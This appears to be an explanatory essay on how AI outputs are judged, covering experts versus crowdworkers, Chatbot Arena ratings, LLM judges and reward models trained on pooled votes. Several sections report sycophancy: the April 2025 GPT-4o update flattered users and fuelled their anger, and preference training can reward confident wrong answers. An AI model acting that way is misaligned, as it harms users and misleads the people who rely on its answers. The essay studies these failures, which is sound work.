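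Crowdworkers often rate the same text more generously than experts do. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, both groups rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They answered four sets of questions about each conversation, 21 in all. The crowdworkers' average rating was higher than the experts' on 18 of the 21. The median agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.58 between experts and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers.

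One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone has. One crowdworker agreed, but three others read the reply as validating the person's emotions, encouraging them to say more, and showing understanding. In this set, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, while no two experts disagreed in that way.

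In other cases the groups used the same criterion and differed only in how much they required to meet it. Another supporter asked, "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" The experts and the crowdworker all counted this as an attempt to explore the person's situation. The experts rated it weak because it left the work of support to the person in distress and their friends, while the crowdworker gave it the highest mark.

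The paper suggests that crowdworkers give supporters credit for good intentions, while experts judge only the words. Crowdworkers may also have put in less effort. The study did not test either explanation.

The experts' stricter ratings were not always more accurate. Nine questions asked how understood, validated or cared for a reply would make the person seeking support feel, and those people had also given their own ratings. On six of the nine, the crowdworkers came closer to these ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. People are the best judges of how they feel, so the experts did worse than the crowd on these questions. Part of the crowdworkers' advantage may not be real, because politeness could have inflated both their ratings and those of the people seeking support. Other questions were about the text itself, such as how much the supporter paraphrased,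 and there is more reason to trust trained readers on those.

Professionals may also object to an answer on behalf of readers who don't share the objection. For *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service*, Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg (2026) recruited 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 and 31 health professionals who worked for a public advice website. Each participant read two questions that young people had sent to the website, each with one answer from GPT-4 and one from a professional, and rated the answers without knowing their source.

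The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly after correction for multiple tests. The young people rated ChatGPT's answers as more relevant and more useful than the professionals' answers, while the health professionals rated the two sources about equally. The comments differed more. Of the professionals, 84% described at least one problem with an answer, compared with 49% of the young people. Sixteen percent of the professionals thought an answer from ChatGPT was too detailed or difficult to process, and 16% objected to difficult words. Only 1% and 4% of the young people, who were the intended readers, made these complaints.

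Other objections relied on professional knowledge that a young reader would probably lack. One professional wrote that an answer should not have mentioned diagnoses at all, and 13% of professionals raised that issue about ChatGPT, compared with 2% of young people. A 17-year-old may find a suggested diagnosis helpful without considering whether anyone can diagnose a stranger from a short message.

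The similar ratings are weak evidence that the groups have similar standards. With only 31 professionals, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Skjuve and colleagues excluded questions about suicidal thoughts, eating disorders and sexual abuse, where professional judgement may matter most. Since the professionals worked for the website, they may have recognised its style in some of the answers.

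### Writing the criteria down

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked people to write down their criteria, because ratings reveal these only indirectly. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had previously had help from a dietitian or tutor. They read a request to an AI system and listed what a good answer should contain, then read three AI answers and revised their lists. Five language models did the same. The table paraphrases some of the results.

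| Request | Expert's criterion | Lay user's criterion | Model's criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this breakfast cereal suitable? | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assess the added sugar in detail |
| How can I lose weight? | Leave out specific diets such as ketogenic or intermittent fasting | Give examples of foods high in protein and low in sugar | Advise against harmful or unsustainable diets |
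| Give a hint for this algebra problem | Offer other approaches, such as one using the order of operations | Go through the steps from the beginning and show where the student is | Guide the student without solving the whole problem |

An answer about the cereal could meet the lay user's and the model's criteria and still fail the dietitian's, because only the dietitian said how much sugar was too much. The models' criteria mostly restated the request in general terms. The lay users cared more about layout and plain language, and wrote no criteria about whether a diet was safe. The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 such safety criteria before seeing any answers and 2.0 afterwards.

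Reading the answers changed what people asked for. The dietitians wrote no criteria about visual layout at first, but averaged 1.4 after seeing well-organised answers. All the groups began to ask for features that the answers already had. Reading answers can help evaluators notice mistakes they hadn't thought to rule out. One dietitian excluded the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer recommended them. But reading answers first can also lead evaluators to treat whatever the model produced as the standard, which is a reason to have experts write their criteria beforehand.

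The experts had different standards. After reading the answers about quadratic equations, one maths teacher wrote that an answer should not describe what the discriminant does, while another wanted its implications included. The study had five experts in each subject, so it can show what kinds of criteria people produce but not how common each kind is. Szymanski and colleagues also gave the models very simple instructions, and better ones might have produced more specific criteria.

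The developers of a system apply another set of criteria. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, built a system that answers questions about scientific papers. Two scientists asked it about papers they had written, and the scientists and a developer then labelled what was wrong with the 68 answers. They shared 20 of the 49 labels they used, while 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. The developer noted missing details in one answer about how a set of microphones was tested. The scientist knew that the answer had left out the main early test and recorded an error of chronology.

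The team sorted the errors into 20 patterns in seven categories, then tried the scheme with ten other scientists. These scientists also judged answers about their own papers, first however they liked and then with a list of questions based on the scheme. Without the list, all ten noticed that the system had misinterpreted a paper, but only one noticed invented citation details, after spotting mistakes in their own name. With the list, eight found such details.

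Scientists presumably object to false citations whether or not a checklist mentions them. Most of these ten had the right standard and the knowledge to apply it, but did not think to check. A checklist can therefore change an expert's verdict without changing the expert's standards. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the scientists always used the checklist on their second look, and they may have found some errors simply by looking again.

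### Professional standards

Employers and editors consider whether they would accept the work from a person, a threshold that most benchmarks leave out. FrontierCode 2.0, a test of AI-written code, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. A maintainer is responsible for a piece of software, and merging a change makes it part of the project. Code can pass every automated test and still be needlessly complicated or duplicate something the project already has. The maintainer may reject it for these faults alone, because they would have to work with the code afterwards.

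Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, applied the same idea to its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

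A model can score 65% and still fail every task because the score includes partial credit and the staff standard does not. A draft article with accurate data, clear charts and the right length could earn two thirds of the points, but an editor would still send it back if it missed the most important finding. Hong found that models struggled to pick out key findings and tended to rely on their first attempt. The verdict also depends on whose job sets the threshold. On a data centre analysis task, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor but not of an employee.

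Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how useful a model is at work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to separate new models from older ones, so a high score shows progress over earlier AI but may reveal little about how the model compares with humans. Designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, which leaves out much of what makes work good. Finally, developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. The first two reasons would apply even without such training, and they help explain how two models can tie on an index but differ by 17 points on tasks that include gathering context and deciding what matters.

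The staff standard reflects one organisation's idea of good work on a small number of tasks, and staff may be unintentionally strict when they grade attempts to automate their own jobs. The result is good evidence about whether Epoch could hand over these tasks today, but weaker evidence about other workplaces.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

Thresholds also change over time. When users complain that a chatbot has got worse, the company may have altered it, or the users may have come to expect more. Chen and colleagues separated these explanations by studying models that could not change, either dated versions that companies had published as fixed or models whose trained parameters had been made public in only one version. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 1,260,967 votes on pairs of these models between May 2023 and August 2024.

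For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 to compare directly. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The rankings were much steadier. From January to August 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). The data begin in May 2023, and the stronger model's share fell during the first months, when few people were voting, so the evidence for stable rankings comes mainly from late 2023 onwards.

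Harder questions explain little of the trend. Rejections still rose by 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject, difficulty and length of the conversations, and by 1.30 points a month for easy questions in English. A change in who was voting cannot fully explain the trend either, because among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, the same voter's rejections rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they joined. Chen and colleagues identified voters by internet address, so some of these "voters" may be several people.

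The most likely explanation is that people got used to better AI, but the data don't show what other AI the voters had used. Within a given month, people with at least ten earlier votes were 2.56 percentage points more likely to reject both answers. Experience may have made them stricter, or strict people may vote more often. Voters were not harsher right after a comparison that included a strong model, which suggests that standards rise slowly.

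Chen and colleagues also cannot tell whether voters raised their threshold (*r*) or noticed more faults and so perceived lower quality (*q*). If voters are noticing real errors they used to miss, their newer verdicts are more accurate. If they are only demanding more, a model that fails today may be as useful as it was when it passed.

Across the whole site, rising standards hid most of the models' progress. By the site's ratings, an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, so a company that watched only this figure would have concluded that AI had not improved.

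The proposed remedy is to keep some unchanged models, or frozen references, in the evaluation. Verdicts on the references show how much the evaluators have changed, and the evaluation's organisers subtract that amount from the change they observe in other models:

adjusted change = observed change − change on the frozen references

Suppose rejections of a model rise from 15% to 24% in six months, while rejections of the frozen references rise by 8 points. Then only 1 point of the 9-point rise is specific to the model.

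Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frozen models. For each model, they estimated the monthly shift from pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that shift from the verdicts on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, 17 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average across all 18 was 1.40 points a month in that direction. After it, the average was 0.19 points, and three models still showed a significant rise.

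The correction works only for changes that affect all models alike. Frozen models also keep receiving new questions, so changes in the questions may still affect the result. Showing people the same saved questions and answers each time would be a stricter test. If users do need more from AI than they did a year ago, their current dissatisfaction is worth knowing about, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the adjusted figure alongside the raw one. They also suggest asking separately which answer in each pair is better and whether it is acceptable. The data end in August 2024, so they cannot show whether standards are still rising at this rate.

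### Whose criteria should count

The case for lay users' verdicts is that AI systems exist to serve them. They know whether they could follow an answer and whether it made them feel understood, and the experts in the empathy study were poor at predicting the latter. Professional criteria can also be habits that matter little outside the profession. A trained writer may admire a difficult narrator, but that is no reason to give one to a reader who wants a story that is easy to follow.

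The case for experts is that lay users judge an answer when they read it, before many of its effects appear. The lay users in the study by Szymanski and colleagues wrote no criteria about safe diets, but they surely wanted diets to be safe, so the dietitians' criteria served a goal they already had. An answer can also affect people other than the user. A programmer may be happy with code that someone else will struggle to maintain, and a user who asks for help with a crime may be satisfied with the answer.

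How much weight an expert's judgment deserves depends largely on whether the expert knows a better way to reach the user's goal or simply has a different goal. An expert who knows that a diet is dangerous or a citation is false should count for more than a lay user who does not, but an expert who prefers longer sentences has no such authority over someone reading for pleasure. Defenders of expert taste can reply that people's goals change as they learn, and that readers may come to love books they would have rejected at first. That is a good reason to offer people difficult books, but a weaker reason to record their current preferences as mistakes.

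In some cases, the better verdict depends on the student's goal. One maths teacher wanted the AI's hint to stop after the first step and leave the rest to the student, while one of the models called for a breakdown of the steps that followed. The teacher's version is probably better for a student who wants to learn algebra, but the model's suits one who only wants to finish the homework. Szymanski and colleagues did not measure which kind of hint taught students more, which would be better evidence than either group's opinion.

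They propose that experts write detailed criteria before anyone sees the answers, lay users judge whether the answers are clear and usable, and models check routine requirements. This gives each group the part it does best, but someone still has to resolve conflicts between them, such as whether the hint should stop after the first step.

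## From individual votes to leaderboards and training data

Developers and leaderboard operators collect thousands of votes and convert them into scores, without settling most conflicts between evaluators case by case. Whose preference prevails therefore depends on who voted and how the score is calculated. This matters because companies compare models by leaderboard position and train new models on the same kind of votes.

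### From a vote to a score

The best-known leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, where visitors write a prompt and vote on two anonymous answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site uses comparisons because thousands of strangers would not apply a marking scheme consistently. Visitors can keep chatting until one model looks better, and they learn the models' names only after voting.

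The site, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking competitors that meet in pairs. Every AI model gets a strength, ξ, and the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Leaderboards usually publish them as ratings, *R*, on the Elo scale familiar from chess:

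P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

Neither formula includes any information about the voter. Suppose 80 lay users and 20 experts compare models A and B, and 60% of the lay users prefer A while 80% of the experts prefer B. A gets 52 of the 100 votes and leads by 14 rating points. If there were instead 80 experts and 20 lay users, with the same preferences within each group, A would get 28 votes and trail by 164 points.

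A voter's expertise affects the prompt they write and the answer they choose, but the site stores the prompt and the vote without recording what the voter knew. Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what such voters ask, using 135,634 votes from April to July 2025. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI. More than 1,000 contained only a greeting such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons, and each of these votes counts as much as a vote between two legal arguments.

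The mix of questions also changes the ranking. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. The overall list would have misled a company choosing a model for that work.

### Errors that voters miss

Jung and colleagues also checked whether voters choose correct answers. They had two AI models mark the answers to maths questions with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 comparisons where both models agreed. In 23% of these, only one answer was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. Voters made mistakes on problems with complex formulas or precise calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. When both answers were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, apparently because they preferred one style of explanation.

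Voters could have checked the answers to some of these questions with a calculator, so they may do worse in subjects where checking is harder. The AI markers can also be wrong, though requiring two of them to agree makes this less likely.

Chiang and colleagues had compared Arena votes with expert verdicts two years earlier. They randomly selected 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo faced Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts, graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, did not know which model had written which answer. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine.

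The "by chance" columns below show how often two people would agree if each chose GPT-4-Turbo as often as they really did but ignored the answers. These figures assume no ties.

| Agreement between | Against Llama-2-13B | By chance | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

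Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They attributed the gap between the crowd and the experts mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because GPT-4-Turbo was so much better than its opponents that almost everyone preferred it. When the opponent was Llama-2-13B, the crowd agreed with one expert no more often than expected by chance. The experts also did not always agree with each other more than with the crowd, since expert 2 agreed with the crowd more often when the opponent was GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts' main advantages may have been time and a search engine, because a graduate student has no special knowledge of most subjects that visitors ask about.

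Random voting mistakes, even many of them, shrink the gaps between models on a leaderboard but leave their order intact, because they pull every win rate towards 50%. Such mistakes may explain why the crowd gave GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of its battles against Llama-2-13B, a lead of 254 Elo points, while expert 1 gave it 89.4%, a lead of 370 points. Mistakes that favour a particular kind of answer are more harmful. If voters regularly prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, more votes will make the wrong ranking look more certain without correcting it.

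### Separating out the experts

In November 2025, LMArena launched an expert ranking based only on difficult questions, described in its *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*. About 5.5% of all prompts qualified. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the general and expert ratings using data from 1 December 2025. Two models that were nearly tied in the general ranking were far apart in the expert one.

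| | General prompts | Expert prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (rating) | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 (rating) | 1465 | 1440 |
| Opus 4.5's lead | −5 | +105 |
| Opus 4.5's expected win rate | 49% | 65% |

The 65% comes from the Elo formula: 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−105 ÷ 400)) = 0.65. Other models scored lower on expert prompts, including versions of GPT-4o, which dropped 29 to 39 points.

LMArena attributes the difference to the higher standards of expert users, but it does not verify who its users are. Instead, a language model estimates from each prompt whether an expert wrote it. In one prompt tagged as expert, the user asked for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it proves that Nash equilibria exist. That user could have been a professor or a student. An expert who asks an everyday question, such as a surgeon who wants a pasta recipe, counts as a general user.

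Even if the language model always guessed right, experts and lay users would still be voting on different prompts. Expert prompts are harder and more often about mathematics or engineering. Opus 4.5 may answer hard questions better than Grok 4.1, in which case lay users who read the same answers might have preferred it too. The shift from 49% to 65% therefore combines the effect of different voters with the effect of different questions. Separating the two effects would require experts and lay users to vote on the same pairs of answers.

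The wider spread of scores on expert prompts is ambiguous in the same way. The top 30 models span 84 points on these prompts, compared with an average of 56 points in random samples with the same number of votes. Voters who make fewer random mistakes would widen the spread, but so would harder questions that expose real differences between models.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, has tried to find out who its voters are. Its rival leaderboard, described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), verifies its users and records their education. More than half have an advanced or professional degree. Scale Labs also takes job titles from users' résumés, and Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that the company would rank models separately for different professions, regions and age groups. This is better evidence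 about the voter than a guess based on the prompt. However, a law degree doesn't make someone an expert on back pain, so the leaderboard would have to match each voter's training to each question.

Presentation still appears to influence educated voters. On Showdown, answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than their rivals won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Scale AI corrects for this by adding terms for length, formatting and loading time to the Bradley–Terry formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first without the correction and fourth with it.

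The correction makes sense if people prefer long answers merely because they look thorough. But a longer answer may contain a warning that the shorter one leaves out, and the correction would then discount a good reason for preferring it. Whoever chooses the correction therefore makes a judgment about quality that the voters did not.

### Two panels, the same outputs

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) had already compared experts and crowdworkers on identical texts. The texts were machine and human translations from the 2020 contest at WMT, an annual machine-translation conference. Professional translators marked every error. A major error added five penalty points, most minor errors added one, and a passage too garbled to analyse added 25. Crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals rated the same translations from 0 to 6.

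The table shows five of the ten English-to-German entries. One human translation was a paraphrase by linguists, who reworded an existing translation as much as they could.

| Entry | Rank in the contest | Crowdworkers' rating (rank) | Translators' rating (rank) | Error points (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 1 | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| Human translation A | 4 | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
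| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 (3) |
| Best machine translation | 3 | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 (4) |
| Worst machine translation | 8 | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) | 2.99 (10) |

The contest ranked the paraphrase last, while the professional translators preferred it to every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues believe that crowdworkers favour literal translations because they are easy to check. A rater who compares a translation with its source word by word will mark down a free translation, even if it conveys the meaning better.

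The contest's English-to-German raters were a mix of researchers and translators, so their ranking is poor evidence about crowdworkers. It is easier to compare the crowdworkers and translators who used the same scale from 0 to 6. The crowdworkers' average ratings of the best and worst entries differed by 0.46, while the translators' differed by 1.84. For Chinese-to-English, the crowdworkers ranked a machine translation first and one of the two human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked the human translations first and second.

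The crowd may have done worse partly because each passage got only one crowd rating but three professional ratings. But professionals who used the simple scale ranked the entries much like professionals who marked every error. So for ranking whole systems, the choice of raters seems to have mattered more than the detailed marking scheme.

Freitag and colleagues also tested automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. Almost all of them matched the translators' ranking better than the contest's human ratings did. An organiser who saw a metric's scores differ from those of the contest's raters might have blamed the metric, even though it was closer to professional opinion.

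Narayanan found a similar pattern in SummEval, the collection of news summaries on which an LLM judge agreed far better with the experts than with the crowdworkers, though both panels were reliable. To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan calculated η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in scores that lies between groups of summaries:

η² = variation between the groups' averages ÷ total variation

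η² by system would be 0 if all 16 summarising systems had the same average score, and 1 if each system always received its own fixed score. Chance alone produces small differences between averages, so each η² needs to be compared with the value expected by chance.

| | η² by system | η² by news article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006 to 0.012 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
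| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| LLM judge | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |

The crowdworkers' ratings did not detectably depend on which system wrote the summary, so a leaderboard based on them would have put the 16 systems in a more or less random order. The crowdworkers did agree about which articles had better summaries, perhaps because they gave high ratings to every summary of an interesting story.

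A better judge would not have agreed more with the crowd. Narayanan tried six versions of the same model as the judge, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The judge's average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings as badly as the judge did. Summary length was also almost unrelated to the crowd's ratings.

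These results come from one dataset, in which only the experts rated a second time, with each other's scores in view. The second round raised agreement among the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.41, which was lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, to 0.71. Either the experts' knowledge or the second round may explain why their ratings distinguished between systems.

Narayanan examined 13 datasets that researchers use to validate LLM judges, and only SummEval allowed this comparison summary by summary. Chatbot Arena's data has no separate groups of voters to compare, so a similar failure there could go unnoticed.

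### Whose standard an LLM judge follows

On SummEval, the LLM judge agreed with the experts, but Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, found the opposite tendency in a much broader test. They had 11 models rate items from 20 datasets, which together contain over 70,000 items with human ratings. On graded scales, every model's ratings correlated more strongly with non-experts' ratings than with experts' ratings. They speculate that non-experts and LLMs may both rely on surface features, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field.

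The two results are compatible. In the broader test, experts and non-experts rated different datasets, so the experts may have worked on material that was harder for LLMs to judge. Narayanan kept the summaries the same but used only one dataset. Both studies tested old models. Together, the studies suggest that an LLM judge can match either kind of panel, depending on the task.

For this reason, a developer's claim that its judge agrees with humans is not very informative unless the developer also reports which humans. Suppose a company tries ten sets of instructions for its judge and keeps the one that best matches its crowdworkers. The judge will then grade millions of answers by something close to the crowdworkers' standard, and if they tend to overlook invented citations, the judge will tend to as well. A small sample of expert verdicts can reveal the problem, but only if the experts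 judge the quality that the company cares about.

The models' agreement with human ratings was especially poor on safety. Cohen's kappa was about zero on a medical safety dataset and as low as −0.24 on a conversation safety dataset. Some of the disagreement arose because models refused to rate sensitive material and the researchers replaced the missing ratings with random ones.

### Training on pooled preferences

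A reward model turns votes into a score for each answer, rather than one for each AI model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the most common method uses the Bradley–Terry formula again. Each record in the preference data contains a prompt *x*, the preferred answer *y⁺* and the rejected answer *y⁻*. The reward model gives each answer a score *r*, and training adjusts it to minimise

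loss = −log[1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)))]

The reward model's loss is small when it already scores the preferred answer much higher than the rejected one. If it scores the rejected answer higher, the loss is large and training pushes the scores in the other direction. When a labeller prefers a confidently wrong answer, training therefore pushes the reward model to score such answers highly. Wen and colleagues showed that this can make a model more convincing but barely more accurate.

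Pooling votes from groups with different preferences causes a further problem, even if everyone reports their preferences honestly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a vote but is missing from the training data, such as the voter's expertise. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard preference learning combines the votes by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often each beats the others on average.

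An invented example shows how this can mislead. A patient asks whether two medicines are safe together, and a model could give one of three answers:

- Answer A is friendly and clear but contains a subtle error.
- Answer B is correct but terse and technical.
- Answer C contains the same error as A and explains it badly.

Sixty percent of the voters are experts, who rank the answers B, A, C. The other 40% are lay users, who miss the error and rank them A, C, B. Each pair of answers appears equally often.

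| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Answer B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Answer C | 0% | 60%\* → 40% | – | 20% |

\* B takes 60% of these votes, which leaves 40% for C.

Most voters prefer the correct answer B to the flawed answer A, but the reward model would score A higher because A easily beats C and the lay users rank B last. Training with this reward model would teach the AI to write answers like A, even though experts cast most of the votes.

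Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose having the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. In the example, B would have a wide range because experts love it and lay users dislike it. Developers would know that evaluators disagree and could find out why. In experiments with chatbots, the method detected hidden context and made the resulting models harder to trick into harmful behaviour.

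A more direct remedy is to record who voted. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) describes and uses, has four verdicts on each of 10,461 comparisons, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject and two from crowdworkers. Researchers could train one reward model on each group's verdicts and see where the two models differ. The experiments in *ResponseRank* had a different aim and used one of the four verdicts, drawn at random, to imitate ordinary data collection. On average, half of the training labels came from experts, but the training data didn't indicate which ones.

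HelpSteer3, part of the training data for *RightDiff* (2026), includes written reasons from professional annotators. These can show whether an annotator rejected an answer for a false claim or for its tone. However, according to Narayanan, HelpSteer3 includes only the three verdicts, out of up to five, that agree most with each other. If only one annotator noticed an error, that annotator's verdict may be left out.

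Adding more lay votes may no longer help much. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models and automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human labels can improve them further. This fits what Freitag and colleagues found in translation. The argument applies less to questions of taste, where the developer may want to predict what ordinary readers prefer.

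Leaderboard votes are also used in training. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions this way before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores inflates a rating even if all the versions are equally good. Several of the team worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but they published their methods and shared their recommendations with its organisers.

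### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and had to choose between the verdicts of ordinary users and those of its own testers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users to please them). Users sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them, so the new signal probably made sycophancy worse.

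Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Experienced staff, who knew the company's written rules for model behaviour, also spent time talking to the model. Some of them said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

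OpenAI trusted the users' positive response and released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

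OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and announced several changes to its process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, hallucination or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even if user tests look good.
- The testers' impressions carry more weight in the final decision.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give detailed feedback.
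- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The testers' expertise in how AI models behave gave them only a partial advantage. They noticed that something had changed but could not identify the fault. The users may have reported their experience accurately. Agreement is pleasant in a single conversation, and the harm of having their anger or doubts confirmed may appear only after they have given a thumbs-up.

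Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks OpenAI made the mistake because researchers are used to trusting what they can measure. Hundreds of figures looked good, and the only contrary evidence was a feeling. He also cites OpenAI co-founder John Schulman's suggestion that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who asks whether their business plan is brilliant is poorly placed to judge a favourable reply. Chatbot Arena and the thumbs-up button both collect votes from the person who wrote the prompt. Asking a second person to judge the answer might reduce the bias, but that person would know less about what the user needed.

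The case is a good reason to investigate disagreements between experts and users, but a weaker reason to always side with the experts. Lambert points out that new models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to say why. If testers feel uneasy about many harmless updates, a rule that their unease always stops a launch would block good updates too. OpenAI's account covers one update that failed, so it cannot show how often testers' unease is a false alarm.

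## When experts disagree and when models outperform them

Measuring how often expert testers raise false alarms requires knowing which alarms were false. Organisers usually decide this by asking more experts and treating whatever they agree on as the truth. This doesn't work when competent experts disagree, or in subjects where models now produce results that few experts can check.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

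In mental health, a bad reply can lead to a death, so developers have good reason to want expert judgment. Jafari and colleagues invented messages from users in distress, varying how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages. Three psychiatrists practiced together for 90 minutes, then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model wrote each one.

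The table shows five of the eight qualities. "Boundaries" means how clearly the reply states the limits of what an AI can offer.

| Quality | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
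| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |

A single psychiatrist's ratings were below 0.40, and therefore poor by the usual convention, on all eight qualities.

Disagreement also varied with the subject. Jafari and colleagues measured it by mean absolute deviation, the average distance between the ratings and the panel's mean. It was 0.602 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, 0.598 for those that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The abstract nonetheless describes suicide and self-harm as the most disputed categories. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but it is only about 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

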